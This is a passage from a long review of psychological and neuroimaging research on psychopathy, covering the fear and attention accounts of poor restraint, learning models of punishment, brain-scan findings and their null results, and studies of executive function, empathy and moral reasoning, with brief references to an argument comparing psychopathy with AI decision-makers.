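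Hamilton and colleagues point out that much of what keeps people out of trouble is usually outside the focus of attention. Laws, moral conventions, long-term plans and past experience are seldom useful for getting the wallet. Newman, Gorenstein and Kelsey wrote in 1983 that more immediate cues could "eclipse" such considerations. The problem would also build up over time, because someone who does not stop to think about a bad outcome forms only a weak association between it and the act that caused it, and so has less to remember on the next occasion.

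This explains why the five-second wait in the card game helps, since a pause gives people time to shift their attention from the goal. It also leads to a prediction that low fear does not, which is that people with psychopathy should miss neutral information outside their focus and sometimes do better as a result. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red, and reading the word slows them down. *Altering the Cognitive-Affective Dysfunctions of Psychopathic and Externalizing Offender Subtypes* (Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman, 2015) cites experiments with modified versions of this task in which the distracting information interfered less with psychopathic prisoners than with others.

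Newman and colleagues tested the account on fear in 2010 by measuring the startle reflex in 125 prisoners as they watched for signals on a screen, some of which warned of a possible shock. In one condition, the task required the men to attend to the feature that carried the warning, and in the other, to something else. The psychopathic men startled normally when they were attending to the warning, but significantly less than the other prisoners when they were not. Factor 1 scores gave much the same results as total scores. Factor 1 covers the traits that Kozhuharova and colleagues later linked to weak reactions, so the weak reactions in their pooled studies may also depend partly on what the participants were attending to.

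Newman's laboratory then varied when the warning appeared, testing 87 more prisoners in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders* (2011). Psychopathic prisoners startled less only when the warning appeared after they had started concentrating on something else. If the warning came first, their startle was normal even though the task was about something else. This suggests that people with psychopathy can process a threat well enough unless their attention is already occupied when it appears.

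The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy* claims to have "convincingly demonstrated" that the fear deficit is secondary to an attention deficit. That claim is too strong, because concentrating on a warning might strengthen anyone's reaction to it, making a weak fear response hard to tell from a normal one. Psychopathic men should then still react slightly less than normal when they attend to the threat, but even a study of 125 people would miss a correlation of 0.22 about three times in ten. The two experiments also came from the laboratory that proposed the attention theory.

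Smith and Lilienfeld (2015), in *The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy*, pooled 94 published and unpublished samples with 7,340 participants. Psychopathy correlated with poor response modulation at *r* = .20, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.41. At that size, a randomly chosen person from a psychopathic group would do worse than one from a comparison group about 61 times in 100. The correlation held for tasks with and without emotional content, as Newman had predicted, and for both groups of psychopathic traits.

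Smith and Lilienfeld were not persuaded that this explained psychopathy. The size of the effect varied with the task, the measure of psychopathy, and the participants' anxiety and race. Two statistical checks suggested that studies with weak results were missing from the literature, in which case the true correlation is below .20. They also judged that the hypothesis conflicts with several well-replicated findings about psychopathy, although they thought its newer versions might be useful for treatment.

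Newman and Arielle Baskin-Sommers replied that the review had confused the theory with the tasks used to test it, misread what the theory predicts about passive avoidance, and favoured the low-fear account. They have a point about the tasks, because the theory applies only when a person is already set on one response and something outside that focus ought to interrupt it. Many tasks that involve holding back don't meet that condition. But after seeing a result, researchers can easily decide that the task was unsuitable, as Arnett and colleagues did with their coloured lights. Newman's defence would be more convincing if researchers on both sides agreed before an experiment on whether its task was a fair test.

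### Where the explanations disagree

The correlation for attention (.20) is about as large as the one for bodily reactions to threat (.22), so the pooled results favour neither explanation. The two explanations also predict many of the same failures. Hamilton and colleagues cite Newman and Kosson's passive avoidance experiment as support for both. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need situations in which the two predict different results.

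| Situation | If fear is weak | If attention is narrow | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task directs attention to the threat | Weak reaction | Normal reaction | Normal startle in Newman's 125 prisoners |
| A threat appears and there is no other goal to pursue | Weak reaction | Normal reaction | Weak in Birbaumer and colleagues' study, normal in Schultz and colleagues' |
| Neutral information appears outside the focus | Normal use of it | Poor use of it | Less interference from distractions; a deficit on neutral tasks in Smith and Lilienfeld's analysis |
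| The person has to pause after a loss | Little benefit | Better decisions | Better decisions in the card game |

Most of these results favour the attention account, but it has serious difficulty explaining the results on simple fear conditioning. Birbaumer and colleagues' participants had no reward to pursue, and the psychopathic men knew which face was paired with the pain. They must have paid attention to the faces to learn that, yet their bodies did not react. Schultz and colleagues' participants had to move a cursor throughout the experiment to show how strongly they expected a shock, which kept the threat in mind, and their reactions were normal. The cursor task might explain why the two studies' results differ, but so might the different comparison groups or chance. Giving prisoners from the same institution the conditioning task both with and without the cursor would help to settle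 this.

Newman later joined Hamilton and colleagues in trying to combine the explanations. They suggest that people with psychopathy are slow to put several pieces of information together. Most people reaching for a hot pan see the handle, the steam and the lit burner together and recognize danger. Someone who connects them slowly may react to the handle alone. Over the years, this would leave weaker associations between acts, outcomes and feelings, so the person's fear would also weaken. They expect brain networks to be poorly coordinated but control of deliberate thought to be largely normal. The theory can accommodate most of the findings on both sides, which also makes it hard to disprove, and it relies partly on brain-imaging results that have often been unreliable.

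The two explanations may also apply to different people. A group that reacts weakly on average could include some people with weak fear responses and others whose attention is easily captured by a goal. Group averages cannot separate these two kinds of people, and few experiments have measured both fear and attention in the same people.

### Different causes, different remedies

How to change the behaviour depends on which explanation is right. If a man's fear response is weak, threatening him with a longer sentence will do little, because the extra years will not frighten him either. It may help to appeal to something he does care about, such as money, which Schmauk's prisoners learned to avoid losing. If his fear response works but narrow attention keeps him from noticing it, he might fear the longer sentence a good deal whenever he thought about it. He would need a pause, or a warning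 he could not overlook, just before he acted.

The third step of the argument about AI relies on the assumption that fear is too weak in people with psychopathy. If Newman is right, they have much of the fear that is supposed to restrain them, but it doesn't influence what they do while they are pursuing a goal. Giving any decision-maker, human or artificial, a warning signal would then help little unless something also made it pay attention to the signal.

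Baskin-Sommers and colleagues tested whether people could learn to notice more. They recruited male prisoners with high scores for impulsive and antisocial traits and split them at the middle score for interpersonal and affective traits. Those above it formed the psychopathy group. Those below it formed what the researchers called the externalizing group, whose problem they thought was strong emotion overwhelming self-control. They randomly assigned 124 men to one of two computer-based training programmes, each an hour a week for six weeks, and analysed the results of 103.

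One programme trained attention to context. The men practised, for instance, noticing when the rules of a task had changed and using emotional information to guide their responses. The other trained self-control under stress or temptation, with exercises such as holding their breath and stopping a response when money was at stake. Half of each group received the training meant for their own difficulty, and half received the training meant for the other group. All the men completed five tests before and after the programme, including one of their startle response to a threat.

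The psychopathic men who had trained their attention improved more on these tests than those who had trained their self-control. The two groups' average change scores were 0.31 and −0.15, on a standardised scale where the average for all the men was close to zero. The attention group also did better on the three tests that the researchers had chosen in advance to measure the difficulty associated with psychopathy (0.42 against −0.12). Over all five tests, the externalizing men improved more with self-control training, which makes it unlikely that the attention training was simply the better programme.

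All the men received some training, so the trial cannot show how much they would have improved just from retaking the tests. The scores are relative, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that anyone got worse, although the researchers suggested that the wrong training might have harmed the externalizing men. The main results combine the startle test with the other tests, so it is unclear how far the men's reactions to threat recovered. The researchers did not measure crime, drug use or any other behaviour outside the laboratory, and a man who gets better at noticing a rule change on a screen may still not think of prison when he has a chance to steal.

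## Learning models and brain imaging of reward and punishment

Learning models predict how many losses it should take before a person stops, which neither the fear theory nor the attention theory does. Their parameters measure how much each outcome changes what a person expects and how much that expectation affects the next choice. Psychologists fit these models to people's choices to find out where learning from punishment goes wrong, and neuroscientists look for signs of the same steps in brain scans.

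### A rule for learning from losses

The standard model gives each response a value, V, which stands for how good or bad an outcome the person expects from it. After each outcome, V changes by this rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The outcome, r, might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The prediction error, r − V, is the difference between the outcome and the expectation. The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the error is added to the expectation. A person with a rate of 1 would judge a response only by its latest outcome, and a person with a rate of 0 would never change their expectation. Computer scientists use the same rule to train artificial learners, which receive a loss only as a number.

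A second rule turns the value into a chance of responding:

chance of responding = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

If V is 0, the chance is 50 per cent. Choice sensitivity, β, determines how sharply the chance falls as V becomes negative.

Suppose a man presses a button five times and loses each time, starting from V = 0. If his learning rate is 0.3, the first loss lowers V to −0.3. The second loss is less surprising, so it lowers V by only 0.21, and after five losses V is about −0.83. If his learning rate is 0.05, five losses lower V only to about −0.23. With a choice sensitivity of 3, the quick learner has an 8 per cent chance of pressing again and the slow learner a 34 per cent chance.

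Suppose another man learns quickly, at a rate of 0.3, but hardly minds losing, so that each loss registers as −0.27 instead of −1. After five losses his V is about −0.22, and his chance of pressing again is also 34 per cent. Someone who only counted errors could not tell whether a man learned slowly from losses or gave them little weight.

| Losses so far | Quick learner, full loss | Slow learner, full loss | Quick learner, loss registers weakly |
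|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 34% | 34% |
| 10 | 5% | 23% | 31% |
| 30 | 5% | 9% | 31% |

With longer training, the slow learner gradually catches up, while the man who hardly minds losing stays at about 31 per cent because his V can never fall below −0.27. Many of the classic experiments were too short to tell the two men apart. In the go/no-go task with poker chips, each number appeared only eight times. After eight losses, the two men's chances of pressing would be 27 and 32 per cent, a difference that a small study would miss.

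Even after long training, a man who registers losses in full but has a low choice sensitivity (0.81 instead of 3) would behave exactly like the man who hardly minds them. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by testing rewards as well. Low sensitivity makes all of a person's choices more random, whereas a man who discounts only losses should still learn normally which responses win.

People may also keep repeating a punished act because they overvalue the gain. If an act always brings a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 1, its value settles at −0.5 and the chance of repeating it falls to 18 per cent. If a person counts the gain double, the value settles at 0 and the chance stays at 50 per cent, even though that person has fully learned the loss.

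### What the models find in people

To fit a model, a computer searches for the learning rates and other settings that make a person's sequence of choices most probable. Many models allow one learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected and another for outcomes that are worse. Avoiding an expected loss counts as a better outcome, so a person who expects to lose money and loses nothing has a positive prediction error. This is how people learn that a response is safe.

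Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, used a model of this kind. They screened 411 Japanese students and tested 43 who had either high or low scores for the emotional traits of psychopathy, leaving out those with high anxiety. The students saw four abstract pictures over 240 trials. They could win 10 yen with two of the pictures and lose 10 yen with the other two. In each pair, the right response was to press a key for one picture and hold back for the other. The right response worked only 80 per cent of the time, so the students had to learn from unreliable results.

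The two groups performed about equally well. In the fitted model, they also learned from losses at nearly the same rate (0.160 for the high scorers and 0.154 for the low scorers), but the high scorers learned more slowly from avoiding a loss (an average rate of 0.330, against 0.494). If a student expected a response to turn out badly (V = −0.8) and no loss followed, the first rate would raise V to −0.54 and the second to −0.40. The high scorers were therefore slower to learn that a response was safe. Too little fear of punishment should instead make a person slow to learn which responses are dangerous.

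In one trial out of five, the wrong response also avoided a loss. Oba and colleagues suggest that a student who learned quickly from avoided losses would give too much weight to these lucky outcomes, which would explain how the groups could learn differently and still do equally well.

The model also estimated how much the outcomes mattered to each student, and these estimates again showed almost no difference between the groups (*d* = 0.08). But the best-fitting version used a single number for wins and losses together, so it might not have revealed a student who cared about winning but not about losing. Allowing separate numbers did not improve the fit, which is some evidence against this possibility.

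A second experiment, with 55 students chosen without regard to their scores, only partly replicated the first. Emotional traits had almost no overall correlation with learning from avoided losses (*r* = −0.06), and were associated with slower learning from them only in students with few impulsive traits. Students with stronger emotional traits learned faster from wins (*r* = 0.29), and among anxious students, those with stronger emotional traits learned faster from losses. Oba and colleagues tested seven model settings against three traits and their combinations, so a few significant results could easily have occurred by chance.

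Their model also included the tendency of a punishment cue to make people hold back, even when acting would be the right response. The strength of this tendency did not differ between the student groups. However, Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, found it was weaker in violent offenders with more psychopathic traits. Students may have too few of these traits for the difference to appear.

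People can also learn something and then fail to use it. Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, tried to measure use directly in 36 women who had completed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The women chose 290 times between a blue and a green rectangle, each showing the points it would pay if it turned out to be the right one. They could judge the odds from past results and from the advice of a partner, who was sometimes unhelpful. (A computer actually generated the advice.)

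The model assumed that every woman learned the odds well, then estimated how strongly those odds influenced her choices. If a woman's experience suggests that green has a 70 per cent chance of being right, she will choose as if the chance were 73 per cent when the setting for this influence is 5, and 55 per cent when it is 1. At the lower setting, the points on offer will influence her more than what she has learned.

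Women who described themselves as fearless or hard to worry made less use of past results (*r* = −0.34 and −0.36). Those who described themselves as hard to worry, or as good at charming and manipulating others, made less use of the advice (−0.32 and −0.34). These correlations are imprecise, and the one for fearlessness could plausibly lie between −0.59 and −0.02.

The model assumed that everyone learned at the same rate, so slow learning could have looked like weak use of what people had learned. Brazil and colleagues checked this with a second model that let the rates differ, and its estimates of use agreed well with the first model's (correlations of 0.79 and 0.84). The worst outcome in their task was winning nothing, so the results show only that some people with these traits may give less weight to experience in general.

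### Slow to change

A general slowness to learn could also look like insensitivity to punishment. Moul, Robinson and Livesey suggest in *Antisocial Learning* (2021) that people with callous-unemotional traits judge an act by averaging its results over a longer stretch of the past. Someone who averages the last three results will expect a loss from a previously rewarded act after two losses in a row, while someone who averages the last nine will need five.

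Moul and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with a longer memory and 1,000 with a shorter one on a task in which the better choice becomes the worse one. Those with the longer memory made more errors after the switch, much as offenders with psychopathy had in a 2006 experiment. The simulation treated rewards and punishments alike. A person with the longer memory would look insensitive to punishment whenever an act that used to be rewarded no longer was, but he would be just as slow to notice that a bad option had become a good one. In a stable situation he would do better than most, because a run of bad luck would not mislead him.

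Moul and colleagues did not fit their model to any real person's choices. Oba and colleagues describe a simulation in James Blair's 2004 study of passive avoidance that reproduced the behaviour of psychopathic offenders by assuming a different fault, a weakness in linking things to punishment. Both simulations resemble real data, so the resemblance cannot show which fault people have. The offenders in Blair's study adjusted to the size of rewards but not of punishments, which is hard to explain with a long memory that treats both alike.

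Driessen and colleagues studied how people track changing conditions. Their 86 volunteers guessed whether a blue or a green card would win and bet one to ten points on each guess. Before each guess, they watched a short video of an adviser holding up one of the cards. The cards' odds and the adviser's honesty changed at different times, so participants had to track both.

People with more psychopathic traits did somewhat worse when the adviser's reliability was changing, but not reliably worse when only the odds for the cards were changing. The table gives the correlations for each facet, along with those for theta power, a measure of slow electrical rhythms over the front of the brain that tend to strengthen after a mistake.

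| Facet | Accuracy while the advice was changing | Theta power after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Affective | −0.25 | −0.37 |
| Lifestyle | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Antisocial | −0.23 | −0.36 |

All of these except −0.16 were statistically significant, and the facets hardly differ. But in the fitted model, only antisocial traits were associated with a weaker tendency to revise beliefs about the adviser as his reliability changed (−0.24). People with stronger interpersonal and affective traits did not rely less on advice, contrary to what Driessen and colleagues had expected. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they call these results exploratory.

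The simple learning rule fitted their participants' choices much worse than models in which people learn faster when the world seems to be changing faster. It scored about 8,793 on a standard measure where lower is better, while those models scored about 915. In the study by Brazil and colleagues, the simple rule also did worse for 32 of the 36 women. A person's learning rate therefore depends partly on the task, so a low rate in one experiment may not reflect a lasting trait.

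The fitted models give little support to the idea that losses matter less to people with psychopathic traits. The clearest group difference was in learning from avoided losses, and the groups' overall response to outcomes was about the same. But all three studies that fitted models used students or volunteers from the general population, so they cannot show whether a prisoner with a PCL-R score of 32 also responds normally to losses.

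### Reward and punishment in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In healthy people, the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex respond strongly to unexpected rewards and losses. The striatum is deep inside the brain and includes the caudate and the nucleus accumbens. The orbitofrontal cortex is just above the eyes and overlaps with a larger area called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

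Finger, Marsh and colleagues (2011), in *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate*, scanned 15 adolescents with serious conduct problems and psychopathic traits, and 15 healthy adolescents, during a passive avoidance task. In each round, both groups saw eight drawings. Pressing a button won 100 points for four of them and lost 100 points for the other four. On the first showing everyone was guessing, and both groups pressed for most of the losing drawings. On later showings, the healthy adolescents pressed for an average of 0.05 of the four losing drawings, while the adolescents with conduct problems and psychopathic traits still pressed for an average of 1.15.

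Prediction errors are largest at the first showing, when participants do not yet know what to expect. At that point, the orbitofrontal cortex and caudate responded less in the adolescents with psychopathic traits than in the healthy group. Their orbitofrontal cortex also responded less to winning, but its response to losing was about the same as in the healthy group (*p* = .82). If these adolescents barely registered punishment, their response to losing should have been weaker. Finger and colleagues suggest that such adolescents have trouble using either wins or losses to form expectations. They add that people with psychopathic traits do change their response immediately after a mistake, which fits a problem with forming lasting expectations better than indifference to the loss.

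Researchers have also used the learning rule to interpret brain scans. According to Oba and colleagues, White and colleagues (2013) estimated the value that adolescents placed on each response, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with it. This activity was weaker in adolescents with conduct problems.

In a much larger later study, *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, Zhang, Aloi and colleagues (2023) scanned 178 adolescents aged 14 to 18. Of these, 101 had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent behaviour that violates other people's rights or serious social rules. In the task, each of four shapes usually led to either a win or a loss of $1 or $5 in pretend money. The adolescents with conduct disorder responded correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the others.

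In most participants the striatum responded more to a win than to a loss. This difference was smaller in adolescents with conduct disorder, and smallest in those with stronger callous-unemotional traits. Among the adolescents with conduct disorder, however, these traits had no detectable link with how well they avoided the bad shapes, so Zhang and colleagues' own data do not support their view that a brain which distinguishes less between good and bad results will learn less from them.

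Eighty per cent of the adolescents with conduct disorder also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so ADHD might explain the difference between the groups. It is less likely to explain the link with callous-unemotional traits, which remained when the researchers controlled for ADHD severity.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their results count against Newman's attention theory, because activity in brain regions involved in attention also differed less between wins and losses in participants with stronger callous-unemotional traits. Their task was a weak test of that theory because it left a gap of one to four seconds before each result and another gap after it. A pause of about that length helped psychopathic prisoners in Newman's card game.

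*A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* (Van de Groep, Bos and colleagues, 2023) describes brain scans of another group of adolescents, who had been arrested as children and were scanned at 17. Those who were still antisocial had a weaker response to reward in the striatum but a stronger response to loss in the amygdala, whereas insensitivity to punishment would predict a weaker response to loss.

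In adults, some studies have found stronger responses to reward. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* summarises one by Hosking and colleagues (2017), which found that activity in the nucleus accumbens rose more steeply with the value of a reward in people with more psychopathic traits. Their nucleus accumbens was also less closely coordinated with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and people with weaker coordination had more criminal convictions. This resembles the man for whom a gain counts double, who may know the penalty and give it full weight but still accept the offer because the gain outweighs it.

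Hosking and colleagues linked their results mainly to interpersonal and affective traits. The same review describes a study of reward anticipation that also found a stronger response in the striatum, but linked it to impulsive and antisocial traits. The adolescents had weaker responses, but they were receiving rewards and learning from them, which may involve the striatum differently than evaluating or anticipating a reward does.

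### Null results and selective reporting

Researchers compare so many brain areas, tasks and traits that they will find some differences by chance. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, therefore counted non-significant results as well as significant ones. They reviewed 101 studies of brain activity and structure in adults, covering three areas along the middle of the frontal lobes. Of 1,573 tests, 85.4 per cent showed no significant relationship with psychopathy.

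The significant results conflicted, with some studies finding more activity in people with psychopathy and others finding less, often in the same area. The locations of the differences also varied. Researchers had reported 14 points of reduced activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but only four were mostly inside it.

Deming and colleagues list five studies of reward or punishment that examined this area. Of the 20 tests in those studies, 19 had null results. One of the five, a 2015 study of 32 men by Gregory and colleagues, found no relationship in any of its four tests. In studies of fear conditioning, 13 of 14 results were null, and the exception came from Birbaumer and colleagues' experiment.

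Small studies account for some of the null results. The smallest third of the studies of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex averaged 22 participants. A study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.22, the figure for bodily reactions to threat, only about one time in six. The largest third averaged 123 participants and should detect it about two times in three, or somewhat less often with the strict thresholds common in brain imaging. These larger studies found a significant result, in either direction, in 18 per cent of their tests. A small relationship might still exist, or a larger one limited to certain tasks, but a consistent correlation of 0.22 across tasks looks unlikely.

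The review does not cover the striatum, adolescents, or coordination between brain areas, so it does not contradict Finger's, Zhang's or Hosking's main results. Still, it is a reason for caution about any single finding that nobody has replicated.

People who rely on summaries of this research would rarely see its null results. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, Larsen describes a study he did with Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and Emma Alcott. They collected 38 studies of brain structure in people assessed with Hare's checklist and found that 64 per cent of the 791 results were null. In 45 review articles from the same period, only 9 per cent of the reported results were null on average, and 19 of the reviews mentioned no null results.

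Larsen suspects that some scientists present their field as more successful than it is, but accepts that honest oversight could produce the same pattern. A reviewer who sets out to describe the differences researchers have found will naturally leave out most of the tests that found none. Larsen, Griffiths and Jalava also helped write the 2024 review, so the two main criticisms of this research come from overlapping groups.

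Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs once thought that brain imaging had identified differences linked to psychopathy. In 2020, they pooled studies that had searched the whole brain and concluded that psychopathy went with lower activity in one medial frontal area and higher activity in another, although a different team had reported lower activity in the second area in 2018. Deming and Koenigs then joined Larsen and the others for the 2024 review, which included the studies of particular brain areas that their own analysis had left out.

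Larsen also finds the problem outside the journals. In a 2014 Canadian television documentary, an expert said that psychopathic people have brains that are "hypersensitive to reward". A couple of years earlier, the same expert had co-written a review that called the imaging research "remarkably heterogenous".

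## How far reasoning and moral judgement are intact

The argument about AI begins with the premise that people with psychopathy reason normally. Cleckley formed that impression from talking to his patients, and later researchers have found ordinary IQs in prisoners with psychopathy. But an IQ test doesn't measure how well a person can plan several moves ahead, drop a habit that has stopped working, guess what someone else is thinking or recognise that an act is wrong. Psychologists have tested these abilities separately.

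### Planning and self-control

Executive functions are the skills people use to direct their thinking and behaviour. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024) pooled 50 studies with 5,694 adults from 12 countries, excluding any test that involved emotion, reward or punishment.

One common planning test is the Tower of London, in which people move coloured balls between pegs to copy a pattern in as few moves as possible. Tests of switching include sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Tests of working memory include repeating a string of digits backwards, and tests of inhibition include the Stroop task. In the table, a negative *d* means that people with more psychopathic traits did worse. An asterisk marks a figure that differs reliably from zero.

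| Skill | Psychopathy as a whole | Interpersonal and affective traits | Lifestyle and antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All executive functions | −0.23* | −0.06 | −0.25* |
| Inhibition | −0.20* | −0.07 | −0.23* |
| Planning | −0.50* | −0.12 | −0.44* |
| Switching | −0.12 | 0.15* | −0.06 |
| Working memory | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.24* |

At a *d* of 0.23, a randomly chosen person from a high-psychopathy group would do worse than one from a low-psychopathy group about 56 times in 100. Planning looks more impaired, with a figure of 64 in 100, but studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature, so the real deficit is probably smaller. The deficits were larger in samples with more women, even though psychopathic women had no trouble with passive avoidance in the Wisconsin study.

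Most of the weakness in executive function is associated with impulsive and antisocial traits. Burghart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of antisocial personality disorder that found deficits about twice as large as those they found. Poor executive function therefore seems more closely tied to antisocial conduct in general than to psychopathy.

The two sets of traits differ less clearly than the table suggests, because some questionnaires count boldness as a psychopathic trait and bold people tend to do well on these tests. In studies that used the PCL-R or similar scales, the overall figures for Factor 1 and Factor 2 were close, at −0.18 and −0.23. Other questionnaires give separate scores for boldness (0.06), disinhibition (−0.29) and meanness (−0.05). Burghart and colleagues write that meanness, the closest of these to callousness, also went with deficits, but none of their figures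 for it differs reliably from zero. On this evidence, callousness has little to do with how well people plan or control their responses.

*The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in tests of 811 men. Those with high scores on the interpersonal facet did better at listing words that begin with a given letter. If two men were the same age and alike in other traits, the one with the highest possible interpersonal score would be expected to do better than the one with the lowest by about 3.6 points, on a scale where the typical spread is 3.2. Men with high interpersonal scores also did somewhat better at explaining proverbs and at a version of the Stroop task.

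Men with more antisocial traits did worse on the Stroop task and the proverbs. The affective facet had no reliable link with any of the tests. Together, all the traits and age explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in word-listing scores and 3 per cent in Stroop scores. The link with fluency may be partly circular, since raters score superficial charm in an interview, where a fluent man will seem more charming.

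The ability to stop oneself from acting matters most for restraint, and researchers often test it in its simplest form. In the stop-signal task, people respond quickly to each symbol on a screen but must cancel the response if they hear a tone. They know the rule from the start, so the task does not depend on learning from penalties. In *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022) pooled 17 studies of this task and simple go/no-go tasks, with 1,394 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and performance was −0.143 (plausible range −0.250 to −0.034), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in performance.

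Gillespie and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two sets of traits, unlike Burghart and colleagues, who had more studies and a wider range of tests. Emotional content made no reliable difference either, which is some evidence against Burghart and colleagues' suggestion that people with psychopathy would do worse on tests that involve emotion or money.

### Other people's thoughts and feelings

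Manipulating people seems to require a good grasp of what they think and want, which psychologists call theory of mind. In one test of this ability, participants look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In another, they are given a story and judge whether a character has said something tactless.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. Psychopathic traits correlated with performance at −0.126, so people with more of these traits were slightly worse at inferring what others think and feel. The correlation was −0.130 for interpersonal and affective traits and −0.112 for lifestyle and antisocial traits, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much. In prisons, hospitals and other forensic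 settings the correlation was −0.107, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The results show only a weak relationship between psychopathy and the ability to read people. They do not support the popular picture of psychopaths as unusually good at it, nor do they show anything close to an inability. A study would need about 388 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relationship this weak, and most had far fewer.

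Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing some of that feeling. On many accounts of psychopathy, cognitive empathy is largely normal and affective empathy is missing. A psychopathic con man, for example, would see his victim's distress clearly and not mind it.

*Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (Larsen, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) challenged both the popular view and this more careful one. It reviewed 66 studies that tested empathy or emotion recognition in 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. Of 1,672 results, 89 per cent showed no significant relationship with psychopathy. According to *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary of the review, the researchers counted results instead of pooling them because more than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely and more than a fifth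 of the tests had no reported figures at all.

Counting null results can mislead, because small studies usually miss small effects. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants each. Studies of that size would find nothing significant about 79 per cent of the time if psychopathy correlated with poor empathy at −0.126, and about 95 per cent of the time if there were no relationship at all. The actual figure was 89 per cent, which suggests a very weak relationship or one that appears only on some tests. Larsen and colleagues reasonably reply that the studies with more statistical power had a larger share of null results (89 per cent, against 81 per cent in the weaker studies). If the effect were real but small, the stronger studies should have found it more often.

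Other studies have found impairments in people with psychopathy. *Criminals with psychopathy show impaired cognitive empathy* (Michels, 2015) describes a study in which Brook and Kosson tested 103 offenders and found that those with psychopathy were worse at judging other people's emotions. Song and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis that found a general weakness in recognising emotions, mostly from faces, and a 2022 review in which people with more psychopathic traits described themselves as less empathic. But *Socioemotional processing of morally-laden behavior and their consequences on others* reports the opposite of Brook and Kosson's result in 155 male offenders. When the men watched short clips of one person harming or helping another, those high in psychopathy identified the emotions more accurately than the comparison men.

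Most of these tests measure whether people can name an emotion or how they describe themselves. Someone can do well on them without caring about anyone, so a good score is poor evidence of normal concern for others. Clinicians rate "lack of empathy" on the PCL-R from how a person talks about his victims and how he has treated people, which may reflect his priorities more than his abilities. There is much better evidence that people with psychopathy can usually tell what others feel than that they care about it.

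### Rules about cheating and danger

One experiment, reported in *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* (Ermer and Kiehl, 2010), found a gap in reasoning itself. It used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task, which gives people a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and four cards. Each card has a fact on both sides, but only one side is visible. People have to choose the cards that could show that someone has broken the rule.

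Suppose the rule is "If you borrow my motorcycle, then you have to wash it". Each card stands for one person, with one side showing whether they borrowed the motorcycle and the other whether they washed it. The visible sides read "borrowed it", "did not borrow it", "washed it" and "did not wash it". The cards to turn over are "borrowed it" and "did not wash it", because only those two people could have cheated. Most people find this fairly easy. They do much worse with a rule such as "If a person is from California, then that person will be patient", though the logic is the same and the right cards are "from California" and "impatient".

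According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychopaths Cheat and Take Risks Due to Impaired Social Understanding*, Ermer and Kiehl tested 67 prisoners on three kinds of rules. Some described people, some set terms for an exchange, and some were precautions, such as wearing a surgical mask when working with tuberculosis patients. The prisoners without psychopathy did better on exchanges and precautions than on descriptions, as people usually do. Those with psychopathy did about as well as the others on the descriptive rules but worse on the other two kinds. Ermer and Kiehl report that intelligence, motivation and general antisocial tendencies could not explain this difference.

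If the finding is right, some people with psychopathy are slower to see that an act counts as cheating or that a situation calls for a precaution. Their mistake would come before any feeling about the consequences could restrain them. Ermer accordingly suggested that they might not realise when they are cheating someone.

The result needs some caution because nearly everyone does badly on descriptive rules, which leaves little room for one group to do worse than another. A psychopathic prisoner may also be as able as most people to spot a cheat but care less whether somebody washed a motorcycle. Most people seem to look for cheats without being asked, while someone who doesn't care about fairness may have to work out the answer as an abstract puzzle. In that case, weak concern for the rule would make the reasoning worse, and the first and third steps of the argument about AI would be less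 separate than they look.

### Telling right from wrong

Children of three or four distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They think talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher says it is fine. In 1995 James Blair used this distinction to test whether people with psychopathy understand morality. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his participants as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder", and says that they struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

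The patients in Blair's study mistakenly treated breaches of convention like hitting people, saying that both would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. They may have been unable to see the difference. But the sample was small, and patients locked up for their crimes have an obvious reason to condemn everything.

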